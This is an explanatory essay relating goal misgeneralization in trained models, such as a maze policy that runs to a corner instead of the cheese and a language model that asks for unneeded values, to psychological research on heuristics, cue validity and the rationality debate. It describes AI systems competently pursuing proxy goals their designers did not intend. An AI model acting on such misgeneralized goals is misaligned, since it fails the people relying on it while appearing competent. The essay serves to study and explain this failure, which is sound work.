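# When a model's heuristics fit their environment and when they become goal misgeneralization

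## Cues, heuristics and learned goals

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designers did not intend. The usual example is a simulated mouse that its designers train to find cheese in a maze. In every training maze, the cheese is in the same corner, and after enough practice the mouse reaches it every time. Its behavior fits both the goal "go to the cheese" and the goal "go to the corner", because both require the same steps in every training run. The two goals require different steps only when somebody moves the cheese.

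In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the same corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still navigated competently to the empty corner. Trained networks can also behave less consistently. One of theirs, studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

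Heading for the corner worked as long as the cheese stayed there, and it was quite possibly easier to learn than recognizing cheese. People rely on similar shortcuts. Psychologists have argued for decades over when to call them errors, and in doing so have developed a vocabulary for describing them and for asking where they succeed.

### Cues and their validity

A cue is a feature of a situation that helps one predict something or choose what to do. For the mouse, a square's position in the corner and the look of the cheese are both cues to where the cheese is. A heuristic is a decision rule that uses only part of the available information. Todd and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, give the example of predicting which of two players will win a Wimbledon match by picking the one whose name you recognize and ignoring everything else. In 2003, the pooled name recognition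 of tennis novices correctly predicted 72% of the men's matches, compared with 69% for the Wimbledon experts' ratings. The rule does well because people talk about winners, and it fails where names become familiar for some other reason. Most people seem to sense this, since few would judge Chernobyl a large city just because they have heard of it.

To compare cues one needs a number. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, worked with a question that has a checkable answer: which of two German cities has more inhabitants? Their environment was the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people, and they described each city by nine yes-or-no cues. One of the cues is whether the city has a soccer team in the top league. To find out how good that cue is, take every pair in which one city has a team and the other does not, and leave out the remaining pairs, since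 the cue favors neither city there. Then count how often the city with the team is the larger one (right) and how often it is the smaller one (wrong). The validity of the cue is

validity = right / (right + wrong)

The soccer cue has a validity of 0.87. The 83 cities make 3,403 pairs, and the cue distinguishes between the two cities in about 1,020 of them. In those pairs, it points to the larger city roughly 890 times and to the smaller one roughly 130 times.

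A cue can have high validity but apply to few pairs. The national-capital cue has a validity of 1.00 because Berlin is Germany's largest city, but it helps only with the 82 pairs that include Berlin. Psychologists therefore separately measure a cue's discrimination rate, which is the share of all pairs in which the cue has different values for the two options.

### Three rules for one pair of cities

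Cues still need a rule that turns them into a decision. For example, a person might know all nine facts about both Dortmund and Hannover. The table lists Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data, with the cues in order of validity.

| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Hannover |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | no |
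| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| One-letter license plate | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | yes | no |
| In the former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

The heuristic that made the paper famous is take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, break it into three parts:

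1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decision rule: choose the option which that cue favors.

Neither city is the national capital, so the search goes on. Both have been exposition sites, so it goes on again. Dortmund has a soccer team in the top league and Hannover does not, so the search stops there and the answer is Dortmund. That is correct: the data give Dortmund 599,055 inhabitants and Hannover 513,010. The six cues further down never enter into it. Two of them favor Hannover, and under take-the-best it would make no difference if all six did, because no combination of lower cues can overturn the first one that separates the cities. (The original version has one step before all this. A person who has heard of only one of the two cities simply picks that one.)

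Tallying instead ignores how the cues are ranked. It gives every cue equal weight and counts the points in favor of each city. Dortmund and Hannover each have five, so a person who tallies has to guess.

A linear rule uses everything. Each cue gets a weight, and a city's score is the sum of the weights of the cues it has:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here each x is 1 if the city has the feature and 0 if it does not. In one version that Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested, the weights are the validities themselves. Both cities get 2.40 from the exposition, the train line and the university. Dortmund gets another 0.87 for soccer and 0.56 for the industrial belt, for a total of 3.83. Hannover gets another 0.77 for being a state capital and 0.75 for its license plate, for a total of 3.92. The rule wrongly picks Hannover because two fairly good cues outweigh a very good one and a poor one. Other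 linear rules set the weights differently. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, fits them to known cases and allows for the overlap between cues.

A single pair can't show which rule is better, and it is easy to find one that take-the-best gets wrong. Wuppertal has more than twice the population of Leverkusen, but only Leverkusen has a top-league soccer team. Neither city is a capital or an exposition site, so take-the-best decides on the soccer cue and picks Leverkusen. Tallying and the validity-weighted sum both correctly pick Wuppertal. Over all the pairs, though, take-the-best did about as well as regression despite deciding each pair on a single cue, which surprised even its inventors.

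### How training produces a policy

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it on examples, designers give it an input such as a photograph, compare its output with the right answer, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

Often there is no right answer to copy. Nobody wants to write down the correct step for every square of every maze. Designers then train by reward, a method known as reinforcement learning. The program acts, and a reward function turns what happens into a number: one point for reaching the cheese, say, and nothing otherwise. Training adjusts the parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The product is a policy, a rule that assigns to every situation an action, or a probability for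 each possible action. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the standard measure of a policy's success, the average over many runs of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A mouse trained on this measure has to find the cheese and also has to be quick about it.

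Both methods score a policy only on situations that occur in training. The policy also assigns actions to situations that never came up, since a network produces some output for any input, but those actions are never scored directly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem using two settings of the parameters that do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Because their scores are equal, which one training reaches depends on chance, since the parameters start from random values, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to arrive at some solutions more readily than others.

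In the psychologists' terms, the corner and the look of the cheese are both cues with a validity of 1.00 in the mouse's training mazes. Take-the-best ranks cues by validity, so the two would tie, leaving no reason to prefer the look of the cheese. If the cheese then appears at random on one of a hundred open squares, it will be in the corner about one time in a hundred, while its look will be as good a guide as before.

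Calling the corner a cue is an analogy with limits. Gigerenzer and Goldstein wrote about how people and animals make inferences, and they contrasted simple heuristics with methods that weigh and combine all the information, such as regression and neural networks. A person who uses take-the-best also has a short list of named cues, whereas a network has pixels and parameters, and researchers have to find out by experiment which features it responds to. The dependence on the environment does carry over. A policy that relies on a single cue will do about as well as that cue does in the environment where the policy operates, however it came to rely on it.

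### When the environment changes

A cue's validity depends on the environment. Suppose someone learns the soccer cue on all 83 German cities and then answers questions only about the 13 with more than half a million inhabitants. The cities and their teams are the same, but among those 13 the cue separates 42 pairs and is right in 31 of them, so its validity drops from 0.87 to 0.74. Berlin and Essen, which are large but have no team, weigh more heavily in the smaller set.

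Such a change is a distribution shift, which means that the situations a model meets in use differ from those in its training, either in what they contain or in how often each kind occurs. Some shift is almost unavoidable in the open world, because designers cannot train a system on everything it will meet. Many shifts are harmless. For example, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will cope with new walls if the cheese is still in the corner.

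The harmful cases involve a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but to different behavior in some other situations. "Go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A distinguishing situation is one in which pursuing the proxy gives a worse result by the intended goal. Not every maze with displaced cheese qualifies. If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, the mouse gets it on the way, and the maze provides no evidence about which goal the mouse has.

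Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though training correctly rewarded the intended one. This last condition distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of designers rewarding the wrong thing. The mouse, for example, was never rewarded for reaching an empty corner. If it had run into walls once the cheese moved, it would have lost its competence, which is a different and usually less worrying failure. "Goal" here describes behavior. Shah and colleagues require only that what the model does in the new setting amounts to performing some other task well, and they don't claim that it represents a goal internally or wants to reach it.

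The same pattern can occur without mazes or rewards. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a task in which it had to ask the user for the values of the unknowns in an expression and then compute the result. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Given an expression with one unknown or with three, the model asked the right questions. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. All ten examples fitted "ask for what you need" and "always ask something before answering" equally well, and the expression without unknowns distinguished the two. The examples were in the model's prompt and its parameters never changed, but the ambiguity was the same as in the mouse's case.

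The practical task is to predict, given a trained model and some knowledge of its training environment, whether the cues the model relies on will still hold where people are expected to use it and, if not, what it will pursue.

Several checks help determine whether a model's heuristic fits its environment or has become goal misgeneralization. The first is to decide when relying on a cue counts as an error. The next are whether a few cues are enough in that environment, and whether data were so scarce that a simple rule was the safer choice. It then matters which cue the network actually uses and how harmful relying on it will be in the expected deployment. Because a failure may come from a lost ability or a wrong goal, observers also need a way to tell which occurred. To predict the goal, one can count the training situations in which the candidate goals called for different behavior, and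 look at the order in which those situations came. For highly capable models, answering these questions means forecasting what will motivate them.

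## Deciding what counts as an error

Whether the mouse makes a mistake when it runs to an empty corner depends on the standard used to judge it. *Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop, 2013) sorts theories of good reasoning into two families. Reasoning is rational under rule-based theories if it obeys certain rules, such as those of logic or probability, and under consequentialist theories if it tends to have good results, which may mean true beliefs or useful ones. We can call these standards coherence and success. Much of the psychologists' dispute about heuristics has been over which of them to apply to people.

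### Errors against logic and probability

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded the research program known as heuristics and biases, and a 1974 article in *Science* made it famous. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) later summarized the program's claim that people often make intuitive judgments using a few mental operations that are useful but sometimes lead to characteristic errors. For example, people may judge how common suicide is in a town by how easily cases come to mind, which is the availability heuristic. (In neural network research, "availability" means how easily a network can extract a feature from its input.) They may also guess a stranger's occupation by how closely the stranger resembles the typical engineer or lawyer. This is the representativeness heuristic, and it leaves out how many engineers and lawyers there are.

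The most famous demonstration is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read about a woman of 31 who is single, outspoken and very bright, who studied philosophy, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then decide which is more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Some 80 to 90% pick the second answer, according to Gigerenzer (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*. Probability theory rules it out, because for any A and B

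P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if five in a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people answer by resemblance. The description sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, and resemblance, unlike probability, can be greater for the narrower category. Most participants would even bet on the feminist bank teller, although a bet on the bank teller pays in all the same cases and possibly in others.

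One can reach this verdict without knowing anything about Linda, banks or feminism, which makes the standard easy to apply. Critics came to dislike it for the same reason. But the program never relied on coherence alone. Kahneman and Tversky also compared people's estimates with facts anyone can look up, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, and found that an arbitrary starting number made the estimates less accurate.

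### Success in a given environment

The rival program goes back to Herbert Simon, who compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task environment and the other is the computational ability of whoever is acting. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, conclude that a strategy is rational or irrational only with respect to a particular environment. On their view, a psychologist who compares people's answers with the laws of probability but never studies the environment is using only one blade. They call the fit between mind and environment ecological rationality.

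Gigerenzer also places himself in the tradition of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who wanted experimenters to sample the situations people actually face. This sampling matters in studies of overconfidence, for example. In typical quiz experiments, people who say they are 90% sure of their answers are right about 75% of the time. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suspected that this was because experimenters tend to pick tricky questions, on which a usually reliable cue gives the wrong answer. When they drew the questions at random from an environment, the overconfidence disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky objected that other researchers had also sampled at random, with slightly harder questions, and still found a lot of overconfidence. Todd and Gigerenzer point to a later review of more than a hundred studies, which they say confirms the original result.

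### The exchange of 1996

Gigerenzer (1991) claimed that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky replied five years later in *Psychological Review*, which printed Gigerenzer's rejoinder right after their article.

In that rejoinder, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objected to the standard on two grounds. The first was that frequentist statisticians define a probability as the share of cases in some class that have a given feature, so for them the inequality does not apply to a single person like Linda. The second, which does not depend on any school of statistics, was that Kahneman and Tversky had applied a rule without asking what their participants took the question to mean. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English. In several studies, 20 to 50% of participants also seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller"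 to mean that she is not a feminist, which is a sensible reading when the other option mentions feminism. Gigerenzer thought that working out what a speaker means was a sign of intelligence, and that psychologists were marking it as a fallacy.

One can remove much of the ambiguity by asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement. Klaus Fiedler found that violations then dropped to about 20%, and in some of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's experiments they dropped to zero.

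Kahneman and Tversky mainly objected that they had been misrepresented. They wrote that they had never claimed wording makes no difference, and that they had themselves discovered the effect of asking for counts. In their 1983 study of an imaginary health survey, 65% of participants violated the conjunction rule when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating numbers of people. But they explained the effect differently. They argued that counts make it easy to see that one group lies inside the other. If that is the only reason counts help, they should not help people who see only one of the two questions. To test this, they described 1,000 women like Linda and asked one group of students how many were bank tellers and another group how many were feminist bank tellers. The median answer was in the range of 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers.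 Of the students who saw both questions, 64% respected the rule.

This was a good test, because the two explanations predicted different results. In an article the following year, Gigerenzer pointed out a flaw in it. The new question said "bank tellers and active feminists", which people tend to read as covering all bank tellers and all feminists. When Ralph Hertwig restored the old wording, the effect disappeared. An older Kahneman and Tversky result does not have this problem. They asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of text have "n" as the next-to-last letter, and later how many end in "ing". Every word that ends in "ing" has "n" in that place, yet the median estimate for "ing" was nearly three times as high. Gigerenzer replied that answers given at different times, with other tasks in between, do not violate internal consistency.

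He also attacked the explanations. When people neglect how common something is, researchers credit representativeness, and when people give it too much weight, researchers can credit anchoring, the pull of a starting value. Since the two labels together cover opposite results, researchers can't use them to predict which will occur. Kahneman and Tversky answered that one can measure representativeness without a model of it. When one group ranks occupations by how well a description fits them and another ranks them by probability, the rankings are nearly identical. This is decent evidence that resemblance drives the judgment in that task, but it provides no way to predict when people will rely on something else.

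Both sides conceded some points. Kahneman and Tversky agreed that people generally underweight stated base rates (how common each outcome is) but don't ignore them. They also granted that when different people answer the two questions, the error can't be attributed to any one person. Gigerenzer wrote that there was "no doubt" that judgments of frequency can fail, and that Kahneman and Tversky had been the first to show that counts affect answers to the conjunction problem.

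Neither side changed its position on the standard itself. Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", the view that no standard applies to judgments about single cases, and asked whether giving a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its opposite isn't a mistake. Vranas, in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, finds Gigerenzer's position much milder, reading him as accepting that such standards exist but objecting that researchers took them for granted. Kahneman and Tversky usually argue from rules, but their most persuasive example appeals to consequences. A surgeon tells a patient that she is 99% confident he will recover, when she is right only 75% of the time she says so, and they wrote that the patient has reason to be upset.

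### How much of the quarrel was real

*Ending the Rationality Wars*, by the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, argues that the two camps hardly disagree about how rational people are. Its best example is a question that researchers put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people, what is the chance that somebody who tests positive is ill? Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Only 18% of the Harvard group came close, and 45% answered 95%. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem in counts, 76% of their participants got it right. Critics of the heuristics-and-biases program cite this as an improvement, but Samuels and colleagues point out that they can do so only if the earlier answers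 were worse by the same rule of probability.

They also distinguish two domains in which a mental mechanism's accuracy can be judged. Its proper domain is the information it evolved to process, and its actual domain is all the information in its present surroundings that it will process. Evolutionary psychologists, with whom they group Gigerenzer, say that people reason well in the proper domain. Kahneman and Tversky's program makes no claim about that, and both camps accept that people make many errors in the actual domain.

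Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, rejects Samuels and colleagues' attempt to settle the dispute. He writes that they had asked how often people depart from logic and probability, when the dispute was over whether those are the right standards. He also questions whether incoherent preferences cause harm. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could in theory keep paying to swap one for another until the money ran out. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found more than 100 studies that reported such preferences, but no evidence that anyone had lost money this way. A literature search can only find losses that somebody has measured, so this doesn't show that incoherence is harmless, but it does mean that one can't simply assume the harm.

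### What probability theory is still for

*Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) argues that even if success is the standard, the rules of probability are still needed to explain why a heuristic succeeds. In the paper's analogy, aerodynamics explains why a bird's wing works without implying that the bird does the calculations. Similarly, a theorist can describe behavior as close to optimal without claiming that the person or animal computes the optimum.

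They recommend a method from the psychologist John Anderson. The theorist specifies the goal, models the environment, adds limits on computation where they matter, derives the best behavior under those assumptions and compares it with what people do. If the prediction fails, the theorist revises the assumptions and tries again. They stress that "optimal behavior" is undefined without a goal and an environment. Natural selection cannot replace this analysis, because it explains why an animal has a rule that works but not why the rule works. Gigerenzer's own colleagues have used ordinary mathematics to show when take-the-best succeeds, so the two camps agree more on this point than their slogans suggest.

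The resource-rational position puts a price on thinking:

net value = expected value of the result − cost of computing it

The rational strategy is the one with the highest net value, which may well be a heuristic that makes mistakes. Todd and Gigerenzer object to a similar idea, that people stop searching for information once more searching isn't worth the time and effort. Finding that point exactly requires knowing what the search would turn up, which may be harder than solving the original problem. Chater and colleagues' distinction answers part of this objection, because the theorist can do the calculation instead of the person. But it doesn't help when the theorist can't list the possible outcomes either, which Gigerenzer thinks is true of most important decisions.

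### The mouse in the corner

These psychologists and philosophers were writing about people, so applying their standards to a trained policy is an analogy. The mouse makes no error by the standard of coherence, so a test for coherence would miss the problem. A mouse that always runs to the corner prefers the corner to every other square, in every maze, and nobody could exploit it through a cycle of trades. The network that went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others looks less consistent, though one could describe it as valuing both, and it came closer to what its designers wanted.

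If the standard is success, whether the mouse's behavior counts as an error depends on the details we assume. Suppose a maze has 100 open squares and the mouse always completes its route to the corner, which covers 20 of them. If the cheese appears on a random square, the mouse will come across it 20% of the time.

| What counts as success | Cheese always in the corner | Cheese on a random square |
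|---|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | 100% | 20% |
| Reaching the corner | 100% | 100% |

The policy is the same in all four cells, so calling it "ecologically rational" is incomplete without naming the environment and the criterion. In the training mazes, with cheese as the criterion, the mouse's heuristic is fully ecologically rational, and no other policy would earn more reward. In the random mazes, it is a poor heuristic for getting cheese but still a perfect one for reaching the corner.

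With human heuristics, the person's own goal usually supplies the criterion for error. A tennis fan who bets on the player with the familiar name wants to win the bet, so losing it counts as an error. The mouse has no such goal, unless we credit it with the goal of reaching the corner, and by that criterion it never fails. Its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization only relative to the goal of the designer, who wanted it to get the cheese. The reward function can't replace the designer's goal as the criterion if we look only at the points the mouse earned in training, because it earned the maximum.

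Samuels and colleagues' distinction between proper and actual domains fits the mouse fairly well. The training mazes correspond to the proper domain, and the mazes it meets later correspond to the actual one. But a trait's biological function is, roughly, the effect that has kept the trait in existence, and in the training mazes, running to the corner and getting the cheese always happened together. Training could not have preserved one without the other. So the policy's history doesn't settle what the policy is for, and we again have to ask the designer.

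A resource-rational defense of the mouse would say that looking for cheese costs more than it is worth. Count one point per cheese. A policy that looks for the cheese and always finds it gains 0.8 points on the corner-runner in each maze with randomly placed cheese, and nothing in the others. If such mazes make up a share p of the total, looking is worth a cost of c points per maze when

0.8p > c

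In training p is zero, so going to the corner is better whenever c is above zero. If c is 0.04 points, looking for the cheese is better once more than 5% of mazes have randomly placed cheese. For a person, c might reflect time and attention. A network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic at every step whichever cue its parameters respond to, so once it is trained c is close to zero and the defense mostly fails. The defense still has some force for learning, because the network may need more training to recognize the cheese and the designers may have to build more varied mazes.

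Kahneman, Tversky and Gigerenzer could hardly disagree that the policy gets the cheese in one set of mazes and usually misses it in the other, but they might disagree about whether to call the misses errors. Gigerenzer defended the people who answered the Linda problem because the question had several legitimate readings and the experimenters accepted only one. The mouse's training task also had two readings, and the designers accept only one. By the same argument, the mouse has not reasoned badly, but the designers still needed it to get the cheese. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that such results need explaining whether or not one calls them errors, and that seems the more useful attitude for someone deciding whether to deploy a model.

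The old dispute about single cases mostly doesn't arise here, because a designer can ask how often the mouse will fail over many mazes, but it returns when the designer chooses which mazes to count. Gigerenzer (2001) observed that when a question leaves the class of cases open, people fill one in from their own perspective, often without noticing. A designer who calls a model 99% reliable has done the same. Brunswik's worry about tricky questions applies in the other direction. If testers pick mazes because the cheese is out of place, the failures can show what the mouse pursues, but their share doesn't estimate how often it will fail in use.

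The argument about vague explanations applies equally to models. "The model learned a shortcut" is no better than "people use representativeness" until somebody says which feature the model responds to and when it will follow that feature. Even precise rules like Gigerenzer's can fit behavior that some other process produced. Collins, in *Kahneman’s optimistic view of the mind*, quotes Kahneman's later judgment that simulations show such heuristics could work, while the evidence that people really use them "remains thin and contested". A mouse that ends up in the corner might be responding to the corner's position, to the shape of the walls there, or to a habit of heading up and to the right. All three produce the same behavior in the training mazes, but each would lead to a different failure once the mazes change.

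## Checking whether the environment lets a few cues suffice

One cue was enough in the mouse's training mazes because every cue led to the same square. In most environments, cues sometimes disagree, and a rule that stops at the first cue can then make mistakes that a rule that adds up all the cues would avoid. How often that happens depends on how much each cue matters and which combinations of cues occur, and we can check both.

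Learning the weights from data is a problem of its own, so assume for now that somebody already knows them.

### Weights that later cues cannot outvote

Suppose that every cue is a yes-or-no feature with a positive weight, and that the better option is the one whose features add up to the higher score. The full linear rule computes both scores. A first-cue rule goes through the cues from the heaviest to the lightest and chooses by the first one on which the options differ. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that the two rules always make the same choice if each weight is larger than all the smaller ones together:

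wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₖ

They call such weights noncompensatory, because no collection of later cues can compensate for an earlier one.

To prove this, suppose the options first differ on cue m, which option A has and option B lacks. The cues before m add the same amount to both scores, so after cue m, option A leads by wₘ. The worst case for A is that B has every remaining cue and A has none. B then gains wₘ₊₁ + … + wₖ, which is less than wₘ, so A still wins. If the options don't differ on any cue, both rules give a tie.

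If four cues have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, an option with only the first cue scores 8, and an option with the other three scores 7. These weights are the place values of a binary number, so we can write the options as 1000 and 0111. The first digit from the left where two binary numbers differ determines which is larger, regardless of the digits after it.

With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the first-cue rule is no longer guaranteed to pick the higher-scoring option. It picks an option with only the first cue, which scores 4, over an option with only the other two, which scores 5.

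It is a small failure, though. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, went through all the possibilities. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight different options, which make 28 pairs. When the first weight is smaller than the other two combined, the first-cue rule still gets 27 of the 28 right. It fails only on 100 against 011, so the damage depends on how often that pair comes up.

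One condition of the theorem is that the cues are binary, but much of what a network can extract from an image varies by degree. When cues vary by degree, a small lead on a heavily weighted cue can be outweighed by a large lead on a lightly weighted one. With weights of 8 and 4, a lead of 0.1 on the first cue adds 0.8 points, while a lead of 1 on the second adds 4.

The other condition is the order. Take-the-best ranks cues by validity, and validity need not follow weight. Here is an invented environment of four options with noncompensatory weights:

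| Option | Cue 1 (weight 4) | Cue 2 (weight 2) | Cue 3 (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| B | no | yes | no | 2 |
| C | no | no | yes | 1 |
| D | no | no | no | 0 |

Cue 2 separates B from each of the other options and is right in two of the three pairs, so its validity is 0.67. Cue 3 separates A and C from B and D and is right in three of the four pairs, so its validity is 0.75. Take-the-best therefore checks cue 3 before cue 2 and wrongly picks C over B. Cue 3's high validity comes from option A, which scores well mostly because of cue 1. A cue that contributes little can still rank high if it tends to occur with one that contributes a lot.

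Real datasets rarely meet the condition. Şimşek reports in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* that Martignon and Hoffrage examined 20 datasets and found three in which regression produced noncompensatory weights in the same order as the validities. If the theorem fully explained how well take-the-best performs, take-the-best should do noticeably worse than regression on most of the other 17.

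### Pairs on which the rules agree

Often the sizes of the weights don't matter. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. The linear rule then picks the dominant option for any positive weights. Tallying also picks it, as does a first-cue rule, regardless of the order in which it takes the cues. Of the 28 pairs in the three-cue case, 19 involve dominance.

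A weaker relation, cumulative dominance, requires knowing only the order of the weights. Şimşek gives the example of two piles of coins. One has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile doesn't dominate the second, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But its running count, starting from the most valuable coin, is higher at every stage: 6 to 3, then 10 to 8, then 12 to 9. Anyone who knows which coins are worth more can therefore tell that the first pile is more valuable without calculating the totals, $8.20 and $5.60.

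The reason is a rearrangement of the score. Write d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the first option's lead on each cue. The difference between the scores is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = (w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

If the weights are in descending order, every factor multiplying a running total is positive. An option whose running total never falls below zero, and at some point rises above it, therefore has the higher score. The first-cue rule also picks this option, because the first nonzero running total equals the difference on the first cue that separates the two options. Tallying uses only the last running total, so it either picks the same option or results in a tie.

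Among the 28 three-cue pairs, 27 show cumulative dominance, and the exception is again 100 against 011. This explains why the first-cue rule did so well there without noncompensatory weights. Among the German cities, Dortmund and Hannover also lack cumulative dominance. With the cues in order of validity, Dortmund leads by one after the soccer cue, is level after the state capital cue and trails by one after the license plate cue, so deciding between the two cities requires knowing how much each cue counts.

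To find out how common these relations are, Şimşek collected 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sports, ecology and economics, with between 3 and 21 attributes each. Şimşek then fitted a linear rule to each dataset, using regression that restrains extreme weights, and applied it to pairs of objects left out of the fitting. The analysis covered both the original data and a version in which every graded attribute was split at the median into a yes-or-no cue.

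| Average over 51 datasets | Original data | Yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Fitted rules with noncompensatory weights | – | 17% |
| Pairs where the first cue and the full rule agree | 83% | 93% |

(The dominance rows include pairs in which the two objects come out exactly level.)

In 32 of the 51 datasets, fewer than 1% of the fitted rules had noncompensatory weights. Yet in the yes-or-no data, the first cue that differed between two objects nearly always gave the same answer as the weighted sum of all the cues. Later cues could have reversed that answer, but the combinations needed to do so seldom occurred.

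These figures make simple rules look better than they should, for two reasons. First, the first-cue rule took its cue order from the fitted linear rule, whereas a person or a network would have to learn that order. Şimşek claims only that simple rules can succeed in such environments. Second, the median split discards information. It raised the agreement between the rules but lowered the linear rule's accuracy from 79% to 74%. On the original data, the first-cue rule reached 93.5% of the linear rule's accuracy on average, but only about half in the worst dataset.

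A policy usually chooses among more than two actions. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, studied deterministic elimination by aspects, a rule for such cases. The rule goes through the cues in order of importance and at each one drops the options that lack it, unless all the remaining options lack it. According to *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, this rule picks the cumulatively dominant option whenever one exists, which is often the case with binary attributes.

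### Redundant cues

Conflicts between cues are rare when the cues are redundant, which means that one can largely predict what one cue favors from what the others favor. A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Keep the weights 4, 3 and 2, let half of all options have the first cue, and let the second and third cue each match the first with probability r, independently of each other. The chance that two randomly drawn options form the troublesome pair, 100 against 011, is

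½(1 − r)⁴

When r is 0.5, the cues are unrelated and the pair comes up in about 3% of draws. When r is 0.9, it comes up once in 20,000 draws. When r is 0.1, options with the first cue usually lack the others, and the pair comes up in a third of draws. The weights are the same in all three environments, but stopping at the first cue is a bad policy in the last one.

The cue weights for the German cities fall off too slowly for the theorem to apply. If cues are independent, one can add up their evidence by giving each one the weight ln(v / (1 − v)), where v is its validity. The soccer cue then gets 1.90, which is less than the combined weight of the next two cues, the train line (1.27) and the state capital (1.21). The totals are 2.14 for Dortmund and 2.31 for Hannover, so adding up the evidence wrongly favors Hannover.

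This can be turned into a test of when to stop searching. After finding the first cue that separates two cities, a person estimates the chance that the remaining cues would reverse the judgment, and stops if it is below 5%. Among the German cities, stopping at the first cue reliably passes this test only when two regularities both hold. The cues a person checks first must provide the most evidence, so that later cues add less and less, and later cues must tend to agree with earlier ones. If the person instead starts with the cues that separate the most pairs, strong evidence can come late. If the cues are unrelated, a reversal is much more likely. In either case, many pairs require a longer search. The same holds for 149 Italian cities. American and British cities show little difference between the conditions, perhaps because there are fewer cues for them. This is a test of coherence, since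 it compares a short search with a complete one without using the cities' populations.

Correlations between cues are an imperfect measure of redundancy. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that the correlations between pairs of cues in the German data ran from −0.25 to 0.54, with an average size of 0.19, which looks low. They warned that such a figure means different things for different rules. A linear rule uses all the overlap among all the cues. For take-the-best, a later cue matters only in the pairs that the earlier cues leave undecided, so its overlap with them elsewhere is irrelevant. Hogarth and Karelaia add that correlation can't fully explain take-the-best's success, because in their set of eight options the cues are uncorrelated and the rule still gets 96% of the pairs right.

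### The contests of 1996 and 1999

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the strategies on the German cities with simulated people who recognized anywhere from a few to all of the 83 cities, and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about the cities they recognized. Averaged over these levels of knowledge, take-the-best chose the larger city in 65.8% of pairs, regression in 65.7% and tallying in 65.6%. When people knew every fact about the cities they recognized, regression beat take-the-best, 69.4% to 69.1%. Take-the-best looked up about 6 pieces of information per pair on average, and the others looked up all 20.

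The regression weights and the cue validities were both calculated from the populations of the same cities that the questions were about, so the comparison tested how well each method fit known data. The result shows that using one cue at a time was enough to describe this environment about as well as regression could, but it doesn't show how either method would do on new cities.

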